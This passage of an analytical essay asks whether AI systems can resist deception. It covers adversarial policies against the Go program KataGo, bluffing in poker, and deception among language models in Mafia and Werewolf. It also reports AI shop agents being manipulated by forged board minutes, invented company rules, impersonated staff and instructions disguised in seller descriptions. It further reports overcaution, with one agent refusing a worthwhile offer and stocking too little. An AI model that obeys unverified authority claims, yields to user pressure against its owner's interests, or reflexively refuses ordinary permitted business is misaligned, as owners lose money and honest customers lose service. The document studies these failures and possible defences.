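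The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, an area doesn't count as territory while enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's large area and secured a small corner. KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a rematch.

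They trained a new attacker against the corrected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround them, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring. But its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

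This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the AI a nine-stone head start, which would normally let a human professional beat any opponent almost every time.

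#### Why a ring of stones causes trouble

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the mistake comes from overcounting the empty points a group touches, which partly determine how safe the group is. KataGo's network at the time was *convolutional*, meaning each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. To count the empty points around a long group, the network would have to pass running totals from stone to stone. That works for a line of stones, but in a ring a total can travel all the way round and be counted again, so a group with four empty points might register as having eight or twelve.

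Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even when he kept the position's other important features. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo had few chances to learn about them by playing itself.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

The obvious remedy is to train KataGo on more rings, and from December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started with the attack already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it won 47% of 400 games in which KataGo used 4,096 search steps.

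Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. For one, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other. For the other, they built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They trained new attackers against all three defences. The table includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research.

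| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| More ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker's share of wins fell from 65% to 56% against the May 2024 version, but that version was also searching 16 times as far, so the fall doesn't show that it was safer. With equal search, the attacker's share rose from 27% to 56%, although the two attackers were trained differently.

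All the attackers in the table used variants of the ring trick, such as a larger ring or different stones inside it. A person who knows the trick can deal with any of these variants quite easily, but KataGo had learned to handle only particular shapes. The vision transformer's result suggests that Wu's theory is incomplete, because that network is not convolutional. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training a program only against itself.

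A separate attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but did worse when KataGo searched further.

The defences did work well against the attackers KataGo had trained on, and they meant that new attacks took more computing power. One new attacker, trained against the version from the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. But in their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

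#### Where things stand in late 2026

It is unclear whether the latest Go programs still have this weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and reduced the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 existing games, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

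According to the KataGo project's training page, KataGo began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against the ring trick. In the same month Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He may have had older programs in mind, since the detailed accounts of such wins date from 2023 and 2024.

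#### A mistake that KataGo repeats

Go has no hidden information, so both players can see the ring on the board. The indistinguishability argument therefore doesn't apply, and better training could in principle remove the weakness. Training can't teach an AI to distinguish a forged message from an honest one when the two match exactly.

People blunder too. Shin lost his first game in July after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99%, International Business Times Australia reports. But a professional who lost a large group to a strange trick would look out for it in the next game. KataGo's weights stay the same between games, so the same trick will keep working, and anyone with a copy of the program can practise it in private. The same is true of any company's model between updates.

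KataGo trained entirely by playing against an opponent that was trying to win, but that opponent was always KataGo itself. It rarely built large rings of stones, and it misjudged them when it did.

### A poker player that never spots a bluff

Poker players hide their cards, so a bluff can look exactly like an honest bet. A program can still protect itself against bluffs, as a small game shows.

There is £10 in the pot. One player, the bettor, draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser and keeps it hidden. The bettor can show the card at once, which wins or loses the pot, or can first bet another £10. If the bettor bets, the other player, the caller, must either fold and give up the pot or call by paying £10 to see the card. A bet with a losing card is a bluff.

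A bluff wins £10 if the caller folds and loses £10 if the caller calls. If the caller calls a share *c* of all bets, the average profit from a bluff is

10(1 − *c*) − 10*c*

This is zero when *c* is one half, so a caller who decides by tossing a coin makes bluffing pointless. The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand, assuming the bettor always bets with a winning card.

| Caller's strategy | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with half of losing cards | Bettor always bluffs |
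|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | £5.00 | £7.50 | £10.00 |
| Always calls | £10.00 | £7.50 | £5.00 |
| Tosses a coin | £7.50 | £7.50 | £7.50 |

A caller who always folds believes every bet, so the bettor should always bluff. If the caller always calls, the bettor should bet only with winning cards. Against a caller who flips a coin to decide, the bettor averages £7.50 however often they bluff, and would average less if they didn't bet their winning cards. This caller limits the damage from bluffs without trying to work out which bets are bluffs.

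The bettor also has a safe strategy, which is to bluff with half of their losing cards and average £7.50 whatever the caller does. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more than the equilibrium amount a perfect opponent could win against it. Here it is £2.50 for a caller who always folds or always calls, and zero for one who tosses a coin.

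An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. If the bettor bluffs every time, they average £5 against someone who always calls and £7.50 against someone who decides by coin flip.

#### How much detection would add

Suppose the caller can also detect signs of bluffing, with the same accuracy on bluffs and honest bets. The best strategy is then to call only bets that look like bluffs, just often enough to call half of all bluffs. Bluffing still earns nothing, but the caller loses fewer bets to winning cards.

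| Caller's accuracy | Most the bettor can average |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | £7.50 |
| 54% | £7.13 |
| 74% | £5.88 |
| 100% | £5.00 |

A caller with the 54% accuracy that people typically achieve would save 37p a hand, and one using a 74% accurate detector would save £1.62. But these savings depend on the bettor not learning to hide the signs. If the bettor did learn, and the detector then picked out only 34% of bluffs, a caller who still relied on it would let the bettor average £8.58, more than if the caller had tossed a coin.

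#### From the small game to real poker

Real poker has too many situations to solve by hand, so programs approximate an equilibrium through *counterfactual regret minimisation*. A program plays against itself many times, calculates how much better each alternative move would have done, and then chooses the better alternatives more often.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used a version of this method. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player game in 2019. Neither program watched faces or listened to table talk. Both also bluffed, as the small game would suggest.

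Wang and colleagues suggest that this method might produce more robust Go programs, though it is difficult to apply to games with as many possible positions as Go. They also mention that related techniques have worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go.

#### When the guarantee holds

The coin works because both players know the rules and the stakes. If the bet were £30 instead of £10, the caller should call only a quarter of the time, which would hold the bettor to an average of £8.75. A caller who didn't know this and kept tossing the coin would let the bettor average £12.50.

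The guarantee also strictly requires a two-player *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them £1. If all three toss coins, they break even on average, and none can do better by changing strategy alone. But if two of them secretly agree always to choose heads, the third, still tossing a coin, will be the odd one out half the time and lose £1 a round on average.

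Pluribus therefore had no guarantee of this kind at a six-player table. It won anyway, in games whose rules forbade the professionals to collude.

Refund staff aren't playing a zero-sum game either. They want honest customers to leave happy, and rejecting half of all claims by coin toss would mostly hurt those customers. Chance is more useful for choosing which claims to check.

### Games that people play by talking

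A poker player has only a few types of move, and a program can estimate the value of each. In games that people play through conversation, a move can be any sentence.

In 2022, Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged more than twice its human opponents' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Cicero predicts what other players will do partly from what would benefit them, so it doesn't have to assume they will keep their promises. CTRL-D later used Cicero's estimates of those benefits to detect lies.

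The league results measure Cicero's average performance and don't show how much of its success came from negotiation and how much from good tactics. Its opponents didn't know which player was the program, so they had little chance to study it for weaknesses the way Wang and colleagues' attacker had studied KataGo.

#### Do language models lie better than people?

Mafia and Werewolf are two versions of the same party game. A few players secretly form a team that eliminates someone each night. During the day, everyone discusses who might be on that team and votes to remove a suspect. The secret team has to lie well, and the others have to detect its lies.

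In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) measured only the lying. They ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were mafia, and compared them with 28 human games from an earlier study. They gave GPT-4-Turbo each transcript up to the end of a particular day and asked it to pick the two players most likely to be mafia.

| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
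| Named at least one mafia member | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same, by random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| The same, by random guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the evidence is weak. The averages come from 111 readings of the model transcripts and 87 of the human ones, so a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. On the fourth day, the model mafia were easier to find than the human mafia, though few games lasted that long.

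The two sets of games also differed greatly in length and in how alike the players were. The models wrote roughly 29,500 words per game and the people about 430. Each mafia member in the model games was hiding among copies of itself, which all wrote in much the same way, while the people each had their own habits. A fairer test would put people and models in the same games and have people judge them too.

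On the human games, GPT-4-Turbo was about 18 percentage points better than guessing at finding the mafia. Its score rose from 46% after the first day to 74% after the third, when the transcripts contained more votes and accusations to compare. The study has no score for human readers of the same transcripts, so it can't show whether the model was better than people at this task.

#### Choosing what a winning player would do

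In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) judged models against human play. They collected more than 100 hours of a televised Werewolf show with 48 players and wrote multiple-choice questions about important moments. The correct answer to each was what the best player on the winning side had done. They also checked whether models would have voted as that player did.

About half of the models scored below 0.50, but guessing among nine options, as in the published example, would score only about 0.11. The top players chose the answers, so the test compares models with excellent human play rather than an average person's. A model that answers differently isn't always playing badly, since a good player often has several reasonable choices.

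Song and colleagues identify deception as one of the models' weaker areas, but their deception score combines recognising other players' lies with choosing good lies to tell, so a low score could reflect weakness in either skill. A liar has to predict what listeners will believe, while a listener has to find evidence that separates a lie from the truth. Libratus could bluff well without being able to recognise anyone else's bluff.

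Song and colleagues cite an example from another project that involves only detection. In a game between language models, the model playing the Witch saved a villager from an attack during the night. The next day, a werewolf falsely claimed to have been the victim, and the Witch accepted the claim even though it had saved the real victim itself. It could have detected the lie by comparing the claim with its own move from the night before, without judging whether the werewolf sounded honest.

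## How do AI agents fare with customers and suppliers who lie?

A model that runs a shop can lose real money by believing a claim that its own records contradict, the same mistake that lost the game for the model that played the Witch. An *AI agent* is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, for instance by ordering stock, setting prices and answering customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the start-up Andon Labs have let such agents run small businesses since 2025, and customers soon tried to fool them.

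### A fridge in an office

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff.

Anthropic reports that staff talked the agent into issuing discount codes, and that the agent then let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed that this was a good point and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

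Few of these customers needed to lie. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes to sell at a loss. It had quoted prices for them without doing any research. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. An agent this bad at business would have lost money with honest customers too, so its losses don't show how much harm the tricksters did. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances.

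Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents at AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in. One agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

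That customer exploited the offer without lying. He used the agent's own terms and did the arithmetic correctly, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong. A rule against selling below cost would have blocked the deal.

### A manager and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices on suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also gave it an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and approved or denied requests to treat customers leniently.

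After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The manager turned down more than 100 of the agent's requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item instead of part of it.

An increase in refunds could cancel the savings from giving fewer discounts. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10 each month, for a total of $300. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the shop gives up $40 in discounts and $300 in refunds, or $340 in total. A manager who looked only at the discounts would think the problem was nearly solved, even though the shop was losing $40 more each month.

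The real shop did improve, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager, and gives more credit to mandatory procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to research the price and delivery time before it quoted either. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both were more realistic.

Looking up a supplier's price gives the agent a fact that a persuasive customer can't change. The manager helped much less because it was the same underlying model as the agent and, as Anthropic notes, shared many of its blind spots. Suppose a certain kind of false story fools each of them one time in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, such a story would fool both only one time in 25. If they fall for exactly the same stories, it would still fool both one time in five.

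Anthropic did not test these changes one at a time, so it ranked them by judgment. The models, tools and prompts all changed during the trial, and staff had also begun to tire of haggling with the agent.

The procedures covered only tricks that somebody had foreseen. When staff voted on a name for the AI manager, one employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had chosen "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague named Mihir. The agent believed this without evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and the agent announced that Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to intervene. The agent had a tool for creating and reading online forms, so it could have counted the votes itself.

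### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and invited the journalists to test it. The columnist Joanna Stern describes the result in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version, which ran on the old Sonnet 3.7, stuck to its rules while only a few people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the conversation. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told the agent it had broken a company rule, which he had made up, and must stop charging for goods. It cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them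 all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and the AI manager, at first rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then presented a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also forged minutes of a board meeting at which the directors had suspended the manager's authority and halted all for-profit sales. The agent passed this on to the manager. After the two discussed it, the manager accepted the board's purported decision, and everything became free again.

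The manager's only evidence about the board came from the agent, which had relied solely on Long's documents. A message to Andon Labs, which had set up the machine, would have exposed the forgery.

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been harder to fool. Barry fooled the older version just by asserting a rule, whereas Long produced paperwork to fool the newer one. But Stern calls the minutes obviously AI-generated, so the paperwork may have taken Long little time. If so, the upgrade gave less protection than it would have when forgers had to write every page themselves.

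### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' later agents ran vending machines so well that the company moved on to something harder, opening a café in Stockholm in spring 2026. People make the coffee, and an agent called Mona handles hiring, ordering and most other decisions. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of Andon Labs' founders, reports that the café lost about $6,000 under Gemini, before fixed costs. The agent spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took only $9,000 from customers. Andon Labs said that it had ordered too much and was "easy to fool".

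One customer emailed to say they had been given a 99% discount and asked how to apply it. The agent told them to mention the discount at the till, where a barista could enter it. It accepted the question's premise that the discount existed and never asked who had granted it.

Such tricks can't account for the whole loss. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and Futurism mentions that it bought thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff. These look like ordinary bad purchases, with no sign that a supplier had lied.

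A screen in the café showed a much larger loss, with only 18,486 kronor left by June from a starting stake of 300,000 (about $28,000), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). This loss is presumably larger because it includes fixed costs, which Petersson's figure leaves out.

#### From too trusting to too cautious

Andon Labs then replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Petersson says the new model was much harder to manipulate, and the café's results improved modestly in the model's first month. He also says the comparison is weak because newspapers around the world wrote about the café when it opened, so Gemini had to deal with a burst of attention that GPT-5.5 never faced.

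Sometimes the new agent was too suspicious. A visitor who claimed to have 17,000 followers offered to advertise the café in return for something free, and the agent refused outright. Petersson thought the offer looked worthwhile. If the free order cost the café $5 and an honest influencer brought in ten customers worth $4 each in profit, accepting would pay off on average as long as more than one in eight such visitors were honest. The agent could have improved those odds by looking up the account.

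The café's barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, also noticed a change, telling Nextgov/FCW that the agent used to be flexible but now checked the stock down to the last box. Most of the menu was unavailable when the reporter visited. The agent may have overreacted to the earlier waste, though one visit isn't enough to tell.

When Andon Labs asked the agent to justify the café's opening hours, it analysed past sales and decided that the current hours were best because it had made no sales at other times, when the café had always been closed. A policy of refusing every unusual offer has the same flaw, because the agent never finds out what accepting one would have earned.

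Gemini agreed too easily and GPT-5.5 refused too easily. They could differ only in bias, as the lie-detection tests did under stricter prompts, and GPT-5.5 may be no better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones. To rule that out, Andon Labs would need to count both the honest requests each model refused and the dishonest ones it granted. It appears to have published neither.

Resisting tricks did not make the café profitable either. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days in November brought fewer than ten purchases, and that model fees often matched or exceeded the day's revenue. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, which runs on Claude models, had a similar problem. Between March and June 2026, it made 512 sales for $17,194 and spent $15,744 on model fees, or about $31 per sale. With fees that high, even an agent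 that nobody could fool would struggle to cover its rent.

### The same lies for every model

The shops and the café each ran on one model at a time, and conditions changed between models, so their results can't show which models are hardest to fool. Simulations allow that comparison because researchers can tell every model the same lies.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish at the lowest price, from a place with live music and outdoor seating. The researchers had a business add one of three kinds of false claim to its description: invented awards, invented crowds of satisfied customers, or warnings about food poisoning at its rivals. They counted the payments this business received, out of a maximum of 3.

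Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the claims. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them fairly well, and the dishonest business usually averaged less than one payment. GPT-4o did worse. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, two small models that anyone can download, also did worse, and paid the business more when it boasted of fake awards or popularity. Sellers can also disguise instructions to the AI as part of a description. This often got them every payment from the weaker models, but newer models can resist it. Willison reports that 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of an assistant based on Claude Opus 4.6.

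These results look much better than the ones from the newsroom, but the task was easier. The customers asked for dishes, amenities and low prices, and none asked for an award-winning restaurant, so a model could ignore the awards as irrelevant without working out that they were false. A business that falsely claimed to have outdoor seating would be a harder test, because the agent would need that information to choose.

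Sellers could also win business without lying, because every model strongly favoured the first offer to arrive. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13% in the contractor market. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims best, accepted the first offer every time under some conditions. A business with high prices could exploit this by replying quickly.

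#### Suppliers who cheat

In most of these trials the liars were customers. Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers. An agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent has to deal with adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

An agent can protect itself from some bad suppliers without judging their honesty. It can ask several for a quote, which exposes an inflated price. It can also place a small first order, which limits the damage from a supplier who takes the money and sends nothing. If one new supplier in five never delivers, a first order of $1,000 loses $200 on average, while a first order of $50 loses $10. A dishonest supplier could still deliver the first order and keep the money from the next one.

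In results Petersson presented in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The best balances were around $10,000 at most. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, but that figure doesn't come from a person running the machine. The balance also depends on stock, prices and planning, so the gap doesn't show that people would handle dishonest suppliers better.

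The newer Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than 4.7. Petersson points out that Anthropic had removed training meant to develop business skills. According to a post reproduced on Backlist, the model's failings included weak resistance to adversarial agents. A company therefore can't assume that a newer model will be harder to cheat.

### Why do agents give in?

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems come from training models to be helpful. It says its agents make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs saw the same behaviour at its machines, where agents gave discounts after being explicitly told not to.

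If this explanation is right, better lie detection would solve only part of the problem. In the HAUNT study (2026), when a user insisted, models gave up claims they had judged correctly. Such a model can recognise a falsehood and still act on it. The happy-hour agent worked out that it was heading for bankruptcy only after somebody asked whether its prices were viable. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit target was effective against a stream of exploitative requests.

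Training can also have the opposite effect. Petersson assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 heavily to resist manipulation, which would explain both why it was difficult to fool and why it turned the influencer down.

The length of the conversations may also be a cause. A model can only take a limited amount of text, its *context window*, into account at once. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom agent may have lost track of its goals and rules as instructions and chat filled this window. That would fit Long's 140 messages, and also the café agent, which booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. But the customer who got the 99% discount needed only one email, so a full context window can't be the whole explanation.

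#### Claims that the owner could have checked

Many of the successful lies were about who had permission to do something, such as set a price or give the agent orders. The agent could have checked each of these claims outside the conversation.

| What someone told the agent | What would have settled it |
|---|---|
| A whole department had voted for one name | A vote through an online form |
| A company rule required it to stop charging | The company's managers |
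| The board had suspended the AI manager | Andon Labs |
| An Andon Labs employee wanted cheap laptops | The account behind the displayed name |
| Somebody had granted a 99% discount | A list of valid discounts |

In a case from Andon Labs' safety report, some users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only the sender's name, so it couldn't tell the impostor from the employee. Nobody got a laptop at that price, because a person still had to approve each purchase.

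These lies should be easier to stop than a false refund claim, which requires a shop to find out something like whether a mug broke at a customer's home. The owner of a vending machine already knows who is allowed to change its prices, and only has to put that information where the agent will check it and customers can't edit it.

The owner can also limit what a successful lie can achieve. Suppose a machine holds 100 items that cost $4 each and sell for $5, and the software prevents any discount above 10%. If every customer lies convincingly and gets the full discount, each item sells for $4.50 and the owner still makes $50. Without the limit, one set of forged board papers could cost the owner all $400 of stock. Like the poker player who calls half of all bets, the owner caps the loss without spotting the lie. But a customer with an honest reason for a full refund has to wait for a person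 to approve it.

### The missing human shopkeeper

None of these trials tested a person running the same shop and facing the same tricks, so they show that agents are gullible but not that people would do better.

Andon Labs says that a human would never sell a Cybertruck for $1, and few people would doubt it. It is less clear that a person would have rejected the forged board papers, since a new employee who knew the owners only through a chat channel might well obey official-looking minutes. But most human shopkeepers recognise their colleagues, can phone the boss and worry about losing their jobs. If people did better for those reasons, giving the agent a verified list of staff and a way to contact its owner might close much of the gap.

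The customers were unusual too. Andon Labs reports several attempts to fool its agents on most days at every site, and acknowledges that this made the trials less realistic. The journalists' task was to find weaknesses, and many other users worked at AI companies and probably knew how these models tend to fail. An ordinary café would attract fewer people like that, although some experiments suggest that people are more willing to cheat a machine than a person.

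The published stories are also selective. Long's forged minutes are memorable because they worked, but nobody has reported how many of her colleagues' attempts failed. Without that number, we can't calculate how often lies succeeded in the trials or compare that rate with the 54% or 74% figures for lie detection.

Andon Labs has a method that could support a fairer test. The company copies a real business's history into a simulation and lets different models take over from the same moment. So far it has replayed a listener's request for a Nazi marching song on an AI-run radio station, 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always refused. The company could replay the 99% discount email in the same way and give the same inbox to experienced café managers. The inbox would also need plenty of honest requests.

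## Do deceivers limit the claim that AI will outperform people?

Trials like these invite a general conclusion: AI may beat people at puzzles and board games, but it will fall behind wherever people are free to cheat. In premises, the argument is:

1. In an open setting, where people choose their moves freely and may break the rules, it pays to deceive whoever makes the decisions.
2. A decision-maker who wants to do well there has to tell lies from the truth.
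3. AI cannot do this reliably.
4. People can do it better.
5. That gap will last.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion that AI will not outperform people in open settings doesn't follow. An AI could lose more money to liars than a person would and still earn more overall, because it finds cheaper stock or works through the night. The conclusion also depends on the AI losing more to liars than it gains from everything it does better.

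### Can a program model a liar?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, defend the much broader claim that AI can never equal human intelligence. They argue that the human brain and nervous system form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Their core argument extends easily to deceivers, although it isn't about them. A customer who thinks up a new excuse has a brain of this kind, so by their argument a program trained on old excuses couldn't predict the next one.

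Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, calls their main argument original and their book full of important insights. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, not a logical one, and that they haven't ruled out other kinds of theory.

A simpler objection, in the case of liars, is that a shop deciding on a refund needs only a policy that loses less money than the alternatives, not a model of the customer's brain. The poker programs found such a policy without modelling anybody's brain. Landgrebe and Smith's supporters could answer that a clerk has a human brain too, and can imagine, without any equations, what she would do in the customer's place. That is a real difference, but people presumably use the same ability when they judge whether strangers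 are lying in experiments, and they do only slightly better than chance.

### When nobody has to spot the lie

Deception pays in some open settings. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied *romance-baiting*, a scam in which a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. They cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. But the victims are people, so these profits don't show that AI is easier to deceive.

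A decision-maker may not need to detect lies. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims for £20 mugs, and 50 are false. If it pays them all, it loses £1,000 to liars. If an employee on £15 an hour spends five minutes checking each claim, the checks cost £1,250, which is more than the shop would save even if the employee never made a mistake.

The sum changes if word gets around. Once 200 of the 1,000 claims are false, the shop loses £4,000, and a check that caught a third of the lies would pay for itself. A policy of not checking therefore needs something else to keep false claims rare or cheap. The usual protections each suit different cases:

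| Protection | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | The other party wants something and can pay first | The other party has already paid and wants the money back |
| A limit on each decision | The decision-maker can start small | The decision is all or nothing |
| Insurance | Losses are unrelated to one another | One trick hits every policyholder at once |
| Verification | Someone independent has a record | Only the speaker knows |

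Shopping around protects an agent from inflated quotes and also seems to be profitable. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the best models in the vending-machine simulation use their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Some suppliers offer one deal and then try to substitute another, but an agent can notice that by comparing two emails.

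Some decisions don't allow such workarounds. An asylum officer who hears an account of persecution can't take a deposit or grant asylum in part, and the government the applicant fled may hold the only records. An honest applicant who is wrongly refused could be killed. Doing this job well seems to require telling lies from the truth. But that doesn't show that AI would do it worse than the officer, who also has little more than the applicant's words.

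### How much do people lose to liars?

Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI data quoted in Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Their complaints about phishing, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up passwords or money, rose more than eightfold that year. Australia's financial regulator removed more than 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, 182% more than the year before, according to its consumer website, Moneysmart. The site warns that many people think they would spot an investment scam straight away, and that scammers know what people check for.

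These totals show that people are far from immune to deception, but they don't show what share of lies fool them. Roughly 80 million Americans are over 60, so $4.9 billion is about $60 each. That total includes only reported losses, and nobody knows how many lies the same people saw through. That number is also unknown for the AI agent in the newsroom, so its losses can't be compared with theirs.

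When researchers have tested people and programs on the same lies, people have shown no clear advantage. The detector trained on weekend plans beat human readers, and general language models score about as well as people usually do. But in all of those tests, the judge had only statements or recordings and couldn't ask questions or check the claims. No published study appears to have compared how people and AI agents run the same business when they face the same con artists.

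A suitable test wouldn't be hard to design. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, more than 2,000 Canadians divided a hypothetical $10,000 among six investments in a simulated social media feed. The study aimed to measure the harm from scams that use AI and to test ways of protecting investors. Researchers could give an AI agent the same feed and budget, then compare how much the agent and the human participants put into the fraudulent offers.

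Until someone does this, the claim that people handle deceivers better rests mostly on impressions from the shop trials. Those impressions may well be right for the models tested.

The deceptions people face are also changing. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes a network of scammers who used language models to run fake dating profiles and pose as investment experts and police. They also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. If forgeries like these fool people more often than older ones did, AI could overtake people at resisting deception without getting any better at it.

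### One trick against every copy

The argument is stronger if it assumes that different people fall for different lies, rather than that people are good at detecting them.

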